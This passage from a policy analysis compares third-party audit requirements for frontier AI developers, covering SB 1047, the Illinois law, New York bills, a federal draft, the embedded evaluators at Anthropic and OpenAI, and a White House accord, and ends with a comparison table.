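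Developers also have more control over the auditor's working conditions. They must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but to protect secrets they can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions may be hard to reconcile with the auditor's duty to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require enough written records to support the conclusions. The law does not specify whether the restrictions or the standards take precedence.

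SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General request the unredacted audit report, but in Illinois the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can request the report only "with redactions". Another section of the Illinois law exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected them to obtain some and may have meant to give them fuller access than it did.

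The Illinois audit clause requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but it does not require any state body to write audit rules. SB 1047 auditors would have been in much the same position during 2026, before the first state rules, though no such rules are planned in Illinois.

The penalties are higher than those in SB 1047 for a missing audit. Latham & Watkins puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an audit costs $2 million and each missed audit counts as one violation, a developer that skipped two in a row would save $4 million and risk fines of up to $4 million. From the third year, the fines could exceed the savings. The embarrassment of missing an audit would probably matter more than these sums to a company of this size.

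#### New York

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and does not require audits, as a comparison of the three state laws by Latham & Watkins shows. In July 2025, when the act was still a bill, the California committee described it as including audits and used this as an argument for adding them to SB 53.

The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636*, a bill from July 29, 2026, would make large developers hire a "third party verifier" each year. The verifier would check whether the developer complied with its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements were consistent with the verifier's findings. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary. The bill addresses developers redacting their own audits more directly than any of the enacted laws.

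The New York bill would also bring back accreditation. Developers could choose their own verifiers until 2029, subject to a ban on financial stakes. After that, they could hire only verifiers that a state office had accredited. The office would have to adopt its rules by July 1, 2028, which would leave six months to accredit enough firms.

#### A federal draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have a federal center license verification organizations and require large developers to retain one twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The organizations would judge both whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. They would have access to documents and also to staff,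 which SB 1047 did not clearly guarantee.

A federal law of this kind could replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois agency can designate federal rules as an alternative to the state law if they require independent audits at least as strict and meet its other conditions.

### Whether capable auditors have appeared

Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's sponsor in the House, thought there were enough auditors to justify a mandate. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes him citing a developing "robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms. Lawmakers still moved the mandate's start from 2027 to 2028, and they clarified the auditors' qualifications and how secrets would be protected after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

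Latham & Watkins was less confident. It expects the competence and independence rules to shrink the pool of candidate auditors significantly in the short term, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. It advised developers to start looking for auditors well before 2028. The same division of skills existed in mid-2024, which suggests that few firms had acquired both kinds of expertise during two years of debate.

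The technical side of auditing has made more progress. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

If all six worked full time for a year, they would spend 72 person-months at Anthropic, more than twice the 32 in the Acme example, and they would see events as they happened. The voluntary arrangement therefore probably gives better access than the bill would have guaranteed.

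OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. METR and Apollo Research were already testing models in 2024, so part of the apparent growth in the supply of assessors is existing assessors getting better access.

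The weakness of both arrangements is that they are voluntary. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, and no audit law would stop it from treating METR the same way next year. SB 1047 would have let a developer change auditors but not go without one. The embedded staff also have no statutory list of duties, so they may discover that a model is dangerous but never check whether the company published its safety protocol on time.

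Another difference is that SB 1047, the Illinois law and SB 813 all allow the developer to pay the auditor. If METR still refuses payment for its evaluations, its staff at Anthropic have less reason to be lenient than a firm that needs the fee. They still have some reason, because METR would have much less to evaluate if it lost its access.

#### The White House accord

The newest commitment is the broadest and the least definite. On September 29, 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, the White House said that six of the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

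That list includes every company that SB 1047 would probably have covered in 2026, plus Nvidia. Hiring an auditor in under a month is quick, but these companies can afford it, and some may extend an existing contract. Presumably each company will pay its own auditor.

The government plans to issue minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due to start. SB 1047 also had the awkward order of starting audits before standards were due. The report it required covered more than internal controls. An auditor who examined only those controls could confirm that a company had a safety team with real authority without checking whether the team had run the promised tests.

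If all six companies meet the deadline, the simple form of the supply objection will be much harder to make, though critics could still doubt the quality of the work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that California's new framework was a first step toward a more complex system with "more required or expected audits", and most of the examples so far are expected rather than required.

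### SB 1047 and the later arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Legal force | Frequency | Who sets the standards | Publication | Penalty for no audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Mandatory from 2026 if signed; vetoed | Yearly | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Redacted report, by the developer | Probably only a court order, unless there was harm or an imminent threat |
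| SB 53, July 2025 amendment | Mandatory from 2030; dropped before enactment | Yearly | No state body | Anonymized, aggregated information from the Attorney General | Up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without serious danger |
| AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029; no duty to hire one | None set | The law itself and the Government Operations Agency, for auditors' conduct | Information about registered auditors | None for developers |
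| SB 813 | Voluntary | None set | Government Operations Agency, for designating auditors only | No duty to publish findings | None |
| Illinois law | Mandatory from 2028 | Yearly | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | Summary and redacted report within 30 days, by the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary | Continuing access | The two organizations | METR's reports, with narrow redactions | None |
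| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Voluntary | Depends on the agreed scope | OpenAI and each assessor | Assessors' reports, with possible redactions and delays | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Not yet clear | Federal minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027 | Not yet clear | None in law |
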